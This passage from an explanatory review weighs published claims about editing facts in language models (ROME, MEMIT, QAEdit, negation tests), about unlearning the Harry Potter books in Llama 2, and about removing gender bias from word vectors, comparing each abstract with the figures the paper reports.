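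The scoring is lenient, though, because an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edit would pass with the new answer at 2% and the old one at 1%, even if the model would write something else. This hardly matters for prompts with the original wording, where the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more likely than the old one after a ROME edit. For reworded prompts the gap was 63 points, so other answers could have a larger share of the probability.

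Some of the edited models' text is impressive. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond", so the edit also affected facts that were not part of it. After another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. In a comparison by 15 volunteers, ROME's text fitted the new facts better than the text from limited fine-tuning, but was somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues note that their automatic measures missed the loss of fluency.

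"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes ROME as a tool for studying models, not a practical way to update them, and notes that it edits one fact at a time. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, so even one fact may need two edits.

### Ten thousand edits at once

Later the same year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, computes one change for a whole batch of facts:

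Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the gaps between their current values and their target values. C₀ is the earlier summary of ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. ROME makes the new value exactly right, while MEMIT balances fitting the new values against preserving old knowledge. In the example with two-number keys, setting C₀ to the identity matrix would move the Space Needle's value only halfway to its target, from 3 to 5. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

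The MEMIT abstract claims that the method can handle "thousands of associations", exceeding earlier work "by orders of magnitude". The abstract does not mention side effects, but the paper's conclusion claims "excellent specificity, generalization, and fluency". After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the reworded ones. The earlier method ROME scored about 50% on both when applied 10,000 times in a row.

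The claim about scale was therefore right by the team's measure. "Excellent specificity" is generous, because the score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. In a more practical trial, the team used MEMIT to add the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J, and the edits succeeded on all the original prompts and 94% of the reworded ones.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

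The ROME and MEMIT papers both used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this method. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT change. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers, to see whether edits worked better where tracing had located it.

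Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the study's default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

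The second figure could hardly have been higher, because ROME nearly always worked. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those experiments, the layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

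The abstract by Hase and colleagues says that causal tracing gives no insight into which layer would be best to edit. This claim is well supported for individual facts in the models they tested, the larger of which had 6 billion parameters, but it is slightly too strong for averages over many facts. Meng and colleagues had found that ROME's edits carried over best to new wordings when made in the middle layers, where tracing also showed the largest effects, and MEMIT did considerably worse in late layers. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important.

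Their result weakens one inference in the ROME abstract, which treats successful edits as confirming that the middle layers store facts. If an edit also works at a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact, its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. The result matters less for people who only want to change a model. *CounterMoral (2026)*, which tests edits to moral judgements, applied ROME at a software package's default layer without tracing.

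### Correcting a model's real mistakes

CounterFact tests whether a model can learn something false, but a company would more likely want to correct its model's errors. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who are not the SteerScope team, tested such corrections in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections of search queries, trivia and short factual questions. For each of three models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), they kept the questions that the model got wrong and edited in the right answers.

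They compared six methods: ROME (in a version with a known flaw repaired), MEMIT, FT-M, MEND, GRACE and WISE. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND uses a second network to predict the change in the weights. GRACE and WISE store new facts in added components and use them when a question seems to match an edit.

The abstract reports that editing methods perform "substantially worse than previously reported (38.5% vs. ∼96%)". The higher figure is also what the team measured when it ran the usual tests itself, so the contrast does not depend on comparing different laboratories. In their single-edit experiments, every edit started from the original model. The lower figure is the average for Llama 2 on QAEdit under stricter rules:

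| Method | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% |
| ROME | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% |
| WISE | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 1.2% |

No method scored close to the 38.5% average, which rises to 52% without GRACE and WISE. Excluding these two from the overall result because they scored worst would be unfair, especially as both were recent and had reported near-perfect scores. But someone choosing a method also needs the separate scores. ROME, for example, corrected well over half of the errors.

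Under the strict rules, ROME's score on CounterFact, the dataset on which its inventors had claimed success, fell only from 99.6% to 83.6% with Llama 2, and it was about 87% with the other two models. The results on reworded prompts are a bigger problem for the original abstract. With Llama 2, ROME scored 45.2% on them under the usual rules and 42.0% under the strict ones, compared with 96.4% in the 2022 paper. Some of that gap may reflect the different models and scoring. Yang and colleagues counted how many tokens of the new answer the model got right, while the 2022 paper checked whether the new answer had become more likely than the old one. An edit can easily make "medicine" more likely than "physics" without making the model write "medicine".

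### Teacher forcing and answers that run on

The usual tests use teacher forcing, which means they give the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts the next one. One question in QAEdit is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose the model splits this name into the five tokens "Hor", "acio", "C", "opp" and "ola".

Now suppose the edited model's first choice is "Walter". If it were writing freely, it would continue from "Walter" and might name a man with that first name. With teacher forcing, the test marks "Walter" wrong and replaces it with "Hor". The model then correctly predicts "acio". Given "Hor" and "acio", it predicts "C", and it gets the remaining tokens right in the same way. It scores 4 out of 5, or 80%, even though it would not have produced the correct answer when writing freely.

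Teacher forcing is one of four differences between the usual tests and the strict ones. The strict tests also put an instruction in front of the question ("Please answer the question"), use an LLM judge instead of counting matching tokens, and let the model write until it stops naturally. The usual tests cut it off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues examined these changes separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3. Their results fit together into a sequence, in which each column adds one change to the column before it:

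| Method | Usual test | Instruction added | Free writing | LLM judge | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

ROME's score fell 8 points without teacher forcing, and 23 points when the stopping rule was changed to let the edited model write until it stopped on its own. Without the added instruction, the drops were 2 and 48 points. The abstract singles out teacher forcing as a key issue and does not mention the stopping rule, though the paper names both. Changing the stopping rule lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did for ROME, MEMIT and FT-M. With GRACE, by contrast, most edits stopped working as soon as a short instruction came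 before the question.

The text that follows the right answer therefore matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues give three examples. One model answered "April 1st" correctly, then wrongly added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Another named the right woman, then discussed her boxing. A third answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

Under the judge's instructions, repeated answers count as incorrect even when the answer is right. This is reasonable, since users would notice the repetition, but repeating a fact is a different failure from not having learned it, and a developer could probably fix some of these cases by cutting off the repeated text. The paper does not give separate counts for repetition and false additions, so the 38.5% includes both edits that failed and edits that worked but left the model unable to stop generating text.

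### A thousand edits in a row

A company that corrected its model every week would be editing a model that already contained earlier edits. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one after another, and then tested all of them. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Method | New facts, usual test | New facts, strict test | Unrelated questions, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
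| FT-M | 97.3% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 80.2% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 37.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column measures how well the model kept its other knowledge. With FT-M, the model retained about half of the new facts but lost almost all of its other knowledge. GRACE left that knowledge intact because it changed almost nothing. No method both corrected most of the errors and preserved the rest of the model's knowledge.

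Across the three models, the average success rate on the new facts was 9.3%. The paper reports this as the average for all the methods except FT-M, but the figure includes FT-M's average of 40.5%. The other five methods averaged about 3%, so the critics understated the failure here.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND also failed the usual test, so this collapse does not depend on the stricter scoring. An earlier paper, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting (2024)*, made successive edits to GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, and found that the model first forgot slowly and then broke down. With MEMIT, the slow phase lasted longer and the model was more robust to single destructive edits. Yang and colleagues also observed the slow phase when they used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five batches of 20. Each new batch damaged the earlier ones and was itself less successful.

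The result shows a limit of ROME and MEMIT more than it refutes their inventors' claims. ROME's inventors had said it was for single facts, and MEMIT's had tested large batches of facts inserted all at once. Yang and colleagues also tested batches, and MEMIT did best when they inserted all 1,000 edits together. But no method they tested in batches scored above 30% for 1,000 edits to Llama 3. Meng and colleagues had reported 98.9% for 10,000 edits, although they used a different model, questions and scoring.

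### Negated statements and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (October 2025) asked in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* whether an edited model has learned a fact or has only learned to follow one particular word with another. They edited Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with nine methods, including MEMIT and several of its successors, and made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

Liu and colleagues tested an edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The usual test is to have the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". They added "not" to the end, which makes "English" the wrong answer. They also asked the model whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama 3. The first two columns show how often the model produced the new answer, and the second should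 be low because its prompts end in "not".

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Negated prompt | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

The way ROME and MEMIT change a fact helps explain the failure on negated prompts. The key comes from the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", and a language model computes that token's activations only from the words up to that point, so they are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layers therefore add the same push towards "English" in both sentences, and only the later computation can take account of the "not".

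The abstract says the best methods "collapse even under the simplest negation queries", and the introduction says all nine collapse entirely on all four datasets. The introduction's claim is wrong for Wiki-Counterfact, where Llama 3 gave the edited answer to at most 8.2% of the negated prompts, whichever method was used to edit it.

The negation test also lacks a control, because Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models complete the same prompts. If the unedited Llama 3 tends to write "French" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the failure is partly due to the model's poor handling of negation, and the edit only changed which wrong word it writes. Another test avoids this problem by editing the models with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then using the ordinary prompt. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact,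 Llama 3 responded 81.5% of the time with the answer that the edit was meant to rule out.

The true-or-false results are worse for Qwen, which labeled only 37.3% of MEMIT's CounterFact edits true, though it completed 93.4% of the ordinary prompts as intended. One scoring rule lowers the true-or-false scores. The team excluded statements that the model had labeled true both before and after the edit, since those answers could not be attributed to the edit, but counted statements that changed from true to false as failures. It would have been fairer to exclude every statement that the model had labeled true before the edit. The paper does not show how many cases this affects, but the rule could hardly explain a gap of 56 points unless there were a great many.

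In five of the 72 combinations of model, method and dataset, the edited model scored higher on true-or-false questions than on producing the new fact. The difference was largest for Qwen edited with a method called EMMET, when it produced only 38.2% of the new MQuAKE answers but called 74.1% of the new facts true. In general, though, edited models produce a new fact much more reliably than they recognise it. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the whole approach doubtful, because any method that looks for the smallest change that produces a word will find shortcuts. Their experiments show that nine related methods have this problem after 2,000 edits, but not that a method which also trained on negated and true-or-false examples would have it.

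### How tests changed in 2026

Researchers now routinely take some of this criticism into account. In September 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization (2026)* reported free-writing scores alongside the usual ones, on the grounds that teacher forcing overestimates how usable an edit is. It also tested whether a model could reason from a new fact. For example, a model that has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris should be able to work out that it is in France. A month later, the literature review in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models (2026)* listed the QAEdit findings among the field's standard results.

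Newer papers also check more of the model's general abilities. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models (2026)* tests four abilities before and after editing, as well as new facts and unrelated prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* adapts MEMIT to models that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. It reports no observable loss of general capability on six benchmarks. All six use one-token answers, so they could not detect a model that answers correctly and then rambles. The paper tests the quality of longer text separately.

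The choice of benchmark can determine whether an edited model appears undamaged. *Moir (2026)* tracks an open model, OLMo 2, as the number of edits grows. In one of the paper's two conditions, the model scored 58.6% on MMLU after 100 edits and 55.6% after 200, a loss that a paper could plausibly call small. Over the same hundred edits, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.9% to 0.4%.

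## Making a model forget the Harry Potter books

Unlearning is meant to remove answers from a model, often for a whole body of material at once, whereas model editing replaces them. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B unlearn J.K. Rowling's novels. They write in their abstract that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content" and that its scores on standard tests remain "almost unaffected".

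In a summary Microsoft published on 4 October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich wrote that the model's performance on general benchmarks "remains consistent". VentureBeat made a stronger claim in *Researchers turn to Harry Potter to make AI forget about copyright material*, that "all knowledge of the existence of the Harry Potter books" had been erased.

The researchers chose the novels because nearly everyone knows them. According to MediaPost, Russinovich told Bloomberg that almost anyone could think of prompts to check whether the model retained knowledge of the story. Eldan put the model online and invited people to try to break it, and several teams tried.

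### Four meanings of "forgotten"

Whether the model forgot the books depends on what the word means. It could mean any of these:

- The model does not say it. Someone who asks for Harry's best friends no longer gets Ron and Hermione.
- Nobody can get it by asking in other words, for example with a quiz question, in Spanish or with a jailbreak.
- The model holds no trace of it, in its activations, in the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers, or in how quickly it relearns the material.
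- The model behaves as if it had never been trained on the books. Such a model would still get some questions right by guessing or from encyclopedia articles, so complete ignorance is the wrong target.

Keeping a model from saying something can be very easy. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used only a prompt to make Llama 2 act as if it did not know the Harry Potter novels. In one example, the model responds to a sentence about Hagrid's pets with "I don't think I've ever heard of that before", along with stage directions for blinking and hesitating. The prompt did not change the model's weights, so the model still had everything it had learned about Hagrid.

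Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model retrained without the books. Their tests mostly measured what the model says.

### How the method works

To make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich wanted a harmless alternative for each word, the one a model that had never seen the books would predict. They explain that the more obvious method, penalising the model whenever it predicts the next word correctly, works badly. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty damages the model's grasp of "my name is". If the next word is "Ron", the penalty slowly makes "Ron" less likely, and "Hermione" takes its place.

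They combined two ways of estimating this. One starts by training a copy of the model further on the books, so that it becomes even more inclined to write about Hogwarts. Words whose logits rise in this reinforced copy are probably specific to the books, and the researchers push them down:

v(generic) = v(original) − α × max(0, v(reinforced) − v(original))

Each v is the list of logits for the next token, and α was 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 8 and "his" a logit of 6, and the extra training raises "Ron" to 9 without affecting "his". The formula lowers "Ron" to 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, so "his" now has the higher logit. But if the extra training raises "Hermione" and slightly lowers "Ron", the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" at 8.

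The other way is to change the names. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions from passages of the books and gave generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch, "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Jon" for Harry. The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. A model that predicts "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" is likely to predict something more ordinary when the name is changed to Jon.

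They replaced v(original) in the formula with the predictions on the altered text and took the highest-scoring token at each position as the new label. Then they fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels when given the unaltered books. In one passage, the label after "They directed their" was "gaze" instead of "wands".

Both parts were necessary. The formula alone failed even on simple prompts about Harry's best friends. The name changes alone could lower scores for familiarity with the books just as far, but they did more damage to general ability. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, that version scored 61%, compared with about 66% for the combined method.

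Eldan and Russinovich report about one GPU hour of fine-tuning in their abstract, but roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, or two GPU hours, in the introduction. Both figures seem to leave out the training of the reinforced copy and the calls to GPT-4. The discrepancy hardly matters compared with the 184,000 GPU hours Meta used to train the original model.

### What the first tests measured

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books by having it complete 300 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the prompts from random passages and graded the completions. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as a general reference to wizardry that the prompt had not suggested. A second measure used 30 prompts and added up the probability the model gave to words specific to the books. The table shows both measures and seven capability benchmarks.

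| | Original model | After 120 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| BoolQ | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| PIQA | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| WinoGrande | 66.3% | 65.7% |

If a unique detail earns one point and general wizardry earns a fifth of a point, an average of 0.007 over 300 prompts is about two points in total, down from 87. All seven benchmark scores fell, by 1.4 points on average, so "almost unaffected" is fair. None of the benchmarks covers other fantasy or folklore.

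The model's new answers were often made up. In one, Harry Potter was "a British actor, writer, and director". Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama 2's general tendency to make things up when it lacks an answer. That defence is reasonable if the goal is to match a model that was never trained on the books, because such a model would probably make things up too.

The body of the paper is much more cautious than the abstract. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and argue that these revealed only what one could learn from Wikipedia. They found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader, so they also inspected the final completions themselves. They warn that their tests could miss knowledge that more adversarial methods would find, and that the novels' many peculiar names may have made them easier to forget than non-fiction. But the abstract's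 claim is about "Harry Potter-related content", which includes what is on Wikipedia. It is also about the ability to "recall" that content, which completing sentences does not test very well.

### Asking in other words

The first audit appeared the same month, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It looked for text on which the unlearned model's word probabilities had barely changed, and found 188 of about 1,000 passages from the first four novels and 103 of 1,000 quiz questions. When the unlearned model continued the 188 passages, GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story.

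Some of the model's quiz answers were correct but named the wrong source. The model said that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but placed it in the "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. It said correctly that there is a dragon in the vaults at Gringotts, but attributed this to "the Harry Roper series". It also correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. A model that had not read the books could guess the dragon, but could hardly guess the spider's name. The fine-tuning seems to have disrupted the link between these facts and the name Harry Potter without removing the facts.

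In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter from only ten ordinary prompts. In one, the model defined "muggle" correctly but named Terry Pratchett as the author of the series. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often such mentions occur, but they are enough to support his description of the abstract's claim as "overbroad".

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most varied set of tests. They found that the released model scored 77% lower than the original on the familiarity measure, a smaller drop than the 98% implied by the first paper's figures. They used a later version of GPT-4 as the judge, which may explain some of the difference.

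Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favored the method, because a model scores high by writing names and details from the books, and the fine-tuning had trained it to avoid those words. They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 quiz questions. When the model only had to give the letter of one of two answers, it did not need to write the avoided words, and the gap between the unlearned model and the original became much smaller. When the questions required short written answers, the unlearned model did better than the original.

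These results contradict the claim that the model had lost its ability to recall the books. It had mostly stopped bringing them up. The critics' abstract is also slightly too strong. It describes the unlearned model as "on par" with the original on such questions, but the paper's discussion describes it as "nearly on-par".

Other results from Lynch and colleagues favour the original method. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored lower than Llama 2, although Llama 2 did badly in both languages, which limits what the test can show. Jailbreaks increased familiarity only modestly. The method also lowered the familiarity score more than telling the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter.

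*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) prints three simple questions in Russian, about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape, that the unlearned model answered correctly. It cites Lynch and colleagues for the same observation, but they had found that the forgetting largely carried over to Russian. Both results can be true, since a model can do worse on average in Russian and still answer these three questions correctly.

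Lynch and colleagues also tested for side effects that the seven benchmarks could not detect. They measured the model's familiarity with five related subjects, using 45 to 50 prompts for each. The model had become less familiar with four of them, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the model might also forget closely related material, and suggested further training to restore it.

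### Looking for traces inside the model

A model might fail every quiz about the books and still contain the answers. To check for this, Lynch and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, but somewhat less well for hard questions, where the wrong answer was also plausible. Some of the success on easy questions may come from the right answer being more plausible in general, not from knowledge of the books. A model never trained on the books would have been a useful control, but Lynch and colleagues did not have one.

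The same control is missing from their relearning test. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model's familiarity came close to that of the original Llama 2. This could mean that the model had kept the old knowledge, but 8,000 sentences can also teach a good deal about the series to a model that has never seen it.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* reports that unlearning lowered the probability the model gave to correct answers, but they remained clearly more likely than wrong ones. The researchers also searched for prompts that would make the model produce particular Harry Potter texts. A sufficiently contrived prompt can make a model write almost anything, so they counted a text as memorised only if the prompt was shorter than the text. By that measure, the original model had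 memorised 57% of the texts and the unlearned model 50%. In checks on other models, random strings and news articles published after training never met the condition.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the released model retained traces of the books. Finding no traces would have been weaker evidence that the model had forgotten the books, because a search can rule out only the kinds of trace it is designed to detect.

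### Comparing with a model that never read the books

To test whether a model behaves as if it had never been trained on a text, researchers need to compare it with a model that never was. Retraining Llama 2 without Harry Potter would be far too expensive. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels and on articles from a fan encyclopedia, and another on the articles alone. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the first copy and compared the results with the second.

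The table shows some of the scores. The first three columns measure how closely the model's words match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column measures how well a statistical test can detect that the model was trained on the novels. Zero is ideal, and the team accepted scores from -5 to 5.

| Model | Continues the novels word for word | Answers questions on the novels | Answers questions on the fan articles | Reveals past training |
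|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with a restraint | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| Simplified "Who's Harry Potter?" | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5 |

Gradient ascent is the simple penalty for correct predictions that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. It scores zero on the novels, while the model that never read them scores 28.9, so the zero is not a sign of perfect forgetting. It also scores zero on the fan articles, which shows that gradient ascent had ruined the model. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler form of the same idea, and the restraint keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the fan articles. Its scores on the novels were close to those of the model that never read them, but it lost a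 third of its score on the articles.

The last row is not a fair test of Eldan and Russinovich's method. Lee and colleagues used only the comparison between the original and reinforced models, without the name changes or the fine-tuning. Eldan and Russinovich had already reported that the comparison did not work by itself.

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that "only one algorithm does not lead to severe privacy leakage". On the novels, none of the eight methods avoided it, and all had leakage scores more than 20 points from zero. The exception, gradient ascent, avoided it only on a separate set of news articles, where it scored within 5.2 points of zero. But the model could then no longer answer any of the questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

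Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, tested something closer to the full method. (They are not the Liu team that tested edited models on negated statements.) They rebuilt it from the original paper's description because the code was not available. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are invented, researchers can teach them to a model by fine-tuning and, with little compute, produce a comparison model that never learned about some of them. A statistical test is then used to check whether the unlearned model can be told apart from the comparison model. The rebuilt method failed this test, as did most of the other methods.

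Liu and colleagues also improved the method. To make a model forget the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name with those of 20 other people, one at a time, and record what the model predicts for each. They change the names back in the predictions, average the results, which then don't strongly favor any one birthplace, and train the model on these averages. When asked about a set of real, lesser-known people, the improved model indicated that it lacked the information for more than 90% of the questions. It also did well on the team's other criteria, including resistance to two kinds of jailbreak.

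On TOFU, using one replacement name imitated the comparison model better than averaging over many names, but averaging produced fewer invented answers. A model that has no training data about a person tends to invent a confident answer, and most users would prefer "I don't know". Developers may therefore have to choose between a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material and one that answers "I don't know".

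### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the novels to test new methods. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), for example, uses the collection that Lee and colleagues assembled. Some later methods also do less damage to the model's other abilities. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), the older methods that best suppressed the text of the novels damaged other abilities the most. One of them lowered benchmark accuracy by more than 5%. The paper's new method avoided most of this damage.

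Other methods, such as *Obliviate* (2025), have the narrower aim of stopping a model from reproducing text word for word. In one example from the paper, a model that had been able to recite the opening of the first novel wrote after treatment that the Dursleys took pride in a son called Donald, who "had never once gone through the hedge". The family still lived at 4, Privet Drive. Such a result could satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but the model evidently still retains some information about the book.

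*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports the strongest recent result on removing knowledge. Lizzo and Heck compared seven methods on the TOFU benchmark with three models. Only UNLEARN, their own method, passed the benchmark's test for forgetting on all three. On Llama 3, UNLEARN lowered the score for other abilities only from 0.62 to 0.60, while negative preference optimisation lowered it to 0.23 and still failed the test. A pass means that the statistical test found no clear difference from a model that never learned the facts (p > 0.1), so some difference may remain.

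Lizzo and Heck then asked the same questions in other languages. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved at least 93% of the sampled translations in every language, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. The experiment tested one unlearning method on made-up facts, and results might differ for real personal information from a model's original training.

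Studies still disagree on how far forgetting spreads between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that it stays mostly in the language where researchers apply it, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Lizzo and Heck's earlier paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), found that it often spreads at least partly to other languages. The choice of languages may explain some of the disagreement, because transfer in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) depended on shared script, language family and how much of each language was in the model's training data. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes forgetting in the earlier studies as often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

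A model can also deduce a removed fact from facts it retains. For example, if the identity of someone's aunt has been removed, the model can still work it out if it retains who the person's parents and their siblings are. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists a 2025 benchmark, Eval-DU, that checks for this.

The benchmarks have weaknesses. According to *FAME* (2025), no method in the original TOFU study deleted the material completely without making the model worse. Critics have since called such benchmarks weak measures of progress, partly because results can change when a question combines something the model should forget with something it should keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current evaluations rely on indirect measures and do not verify that the information is gone from the model.

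Lizzo and Heck accept that no test of this kind can certify deletion, which matters where people have a legal right to have their data deleted. They want researchers who claim that a model has forgotten something to list the ways of asking they tested. Their results also suggest how to extend forgetting to more languages. Part of what a model learns about a fact seems to be common to all languages, and a smaller part specific to each one. Removing the common part from the weights made the model forget across languages, whereas removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

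## Removing bias from word vectors and language models

When researchers say they have removed a bias from a model, they may mean that its score on a bias test fell, that they can no longer find a statistical trace of an attribute such as gender in its internal numbers, or that it now treats people more fairly. A method can achieve one of these without the others, which matters for any rule that requires unbiased models.

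Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made an early and influential claim in the abstract of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They write that they can modify a set of word vectors "to remove gender stereotypes" while preserving its useful properties, and that the resulting vectors "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias".

### The gender direction

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes the numbers from the other words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, so words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied vectors of 300 numbers, computed from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", which is why such vectors can solve analogies.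 Subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives roughly that result.

To find a direction for gender, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and extracted the main direction that the ten differences had in common. If g stands for this direction and w for a word's vector, both with length 1, the method replaces w with

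(w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The top line subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction, and the bottom line restores the length to 1.

Suppose each word vector had only two numbers and the first measured gender. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity of two words, which is 0.96 for "nurse" and "she" and 0 for "nurse" and "he". Setting the gender number to 0 turns "nurse" into (0, 0.8), and scaling it back to its original length of 1 makes it (0, 1). Its similarity to both "she" and "he" is now 0.6.

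The method leaves words such as "queen" and "brother" alone because gender is part of their meaning. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both words in a pair.

### What crowd workers thought of the analogies

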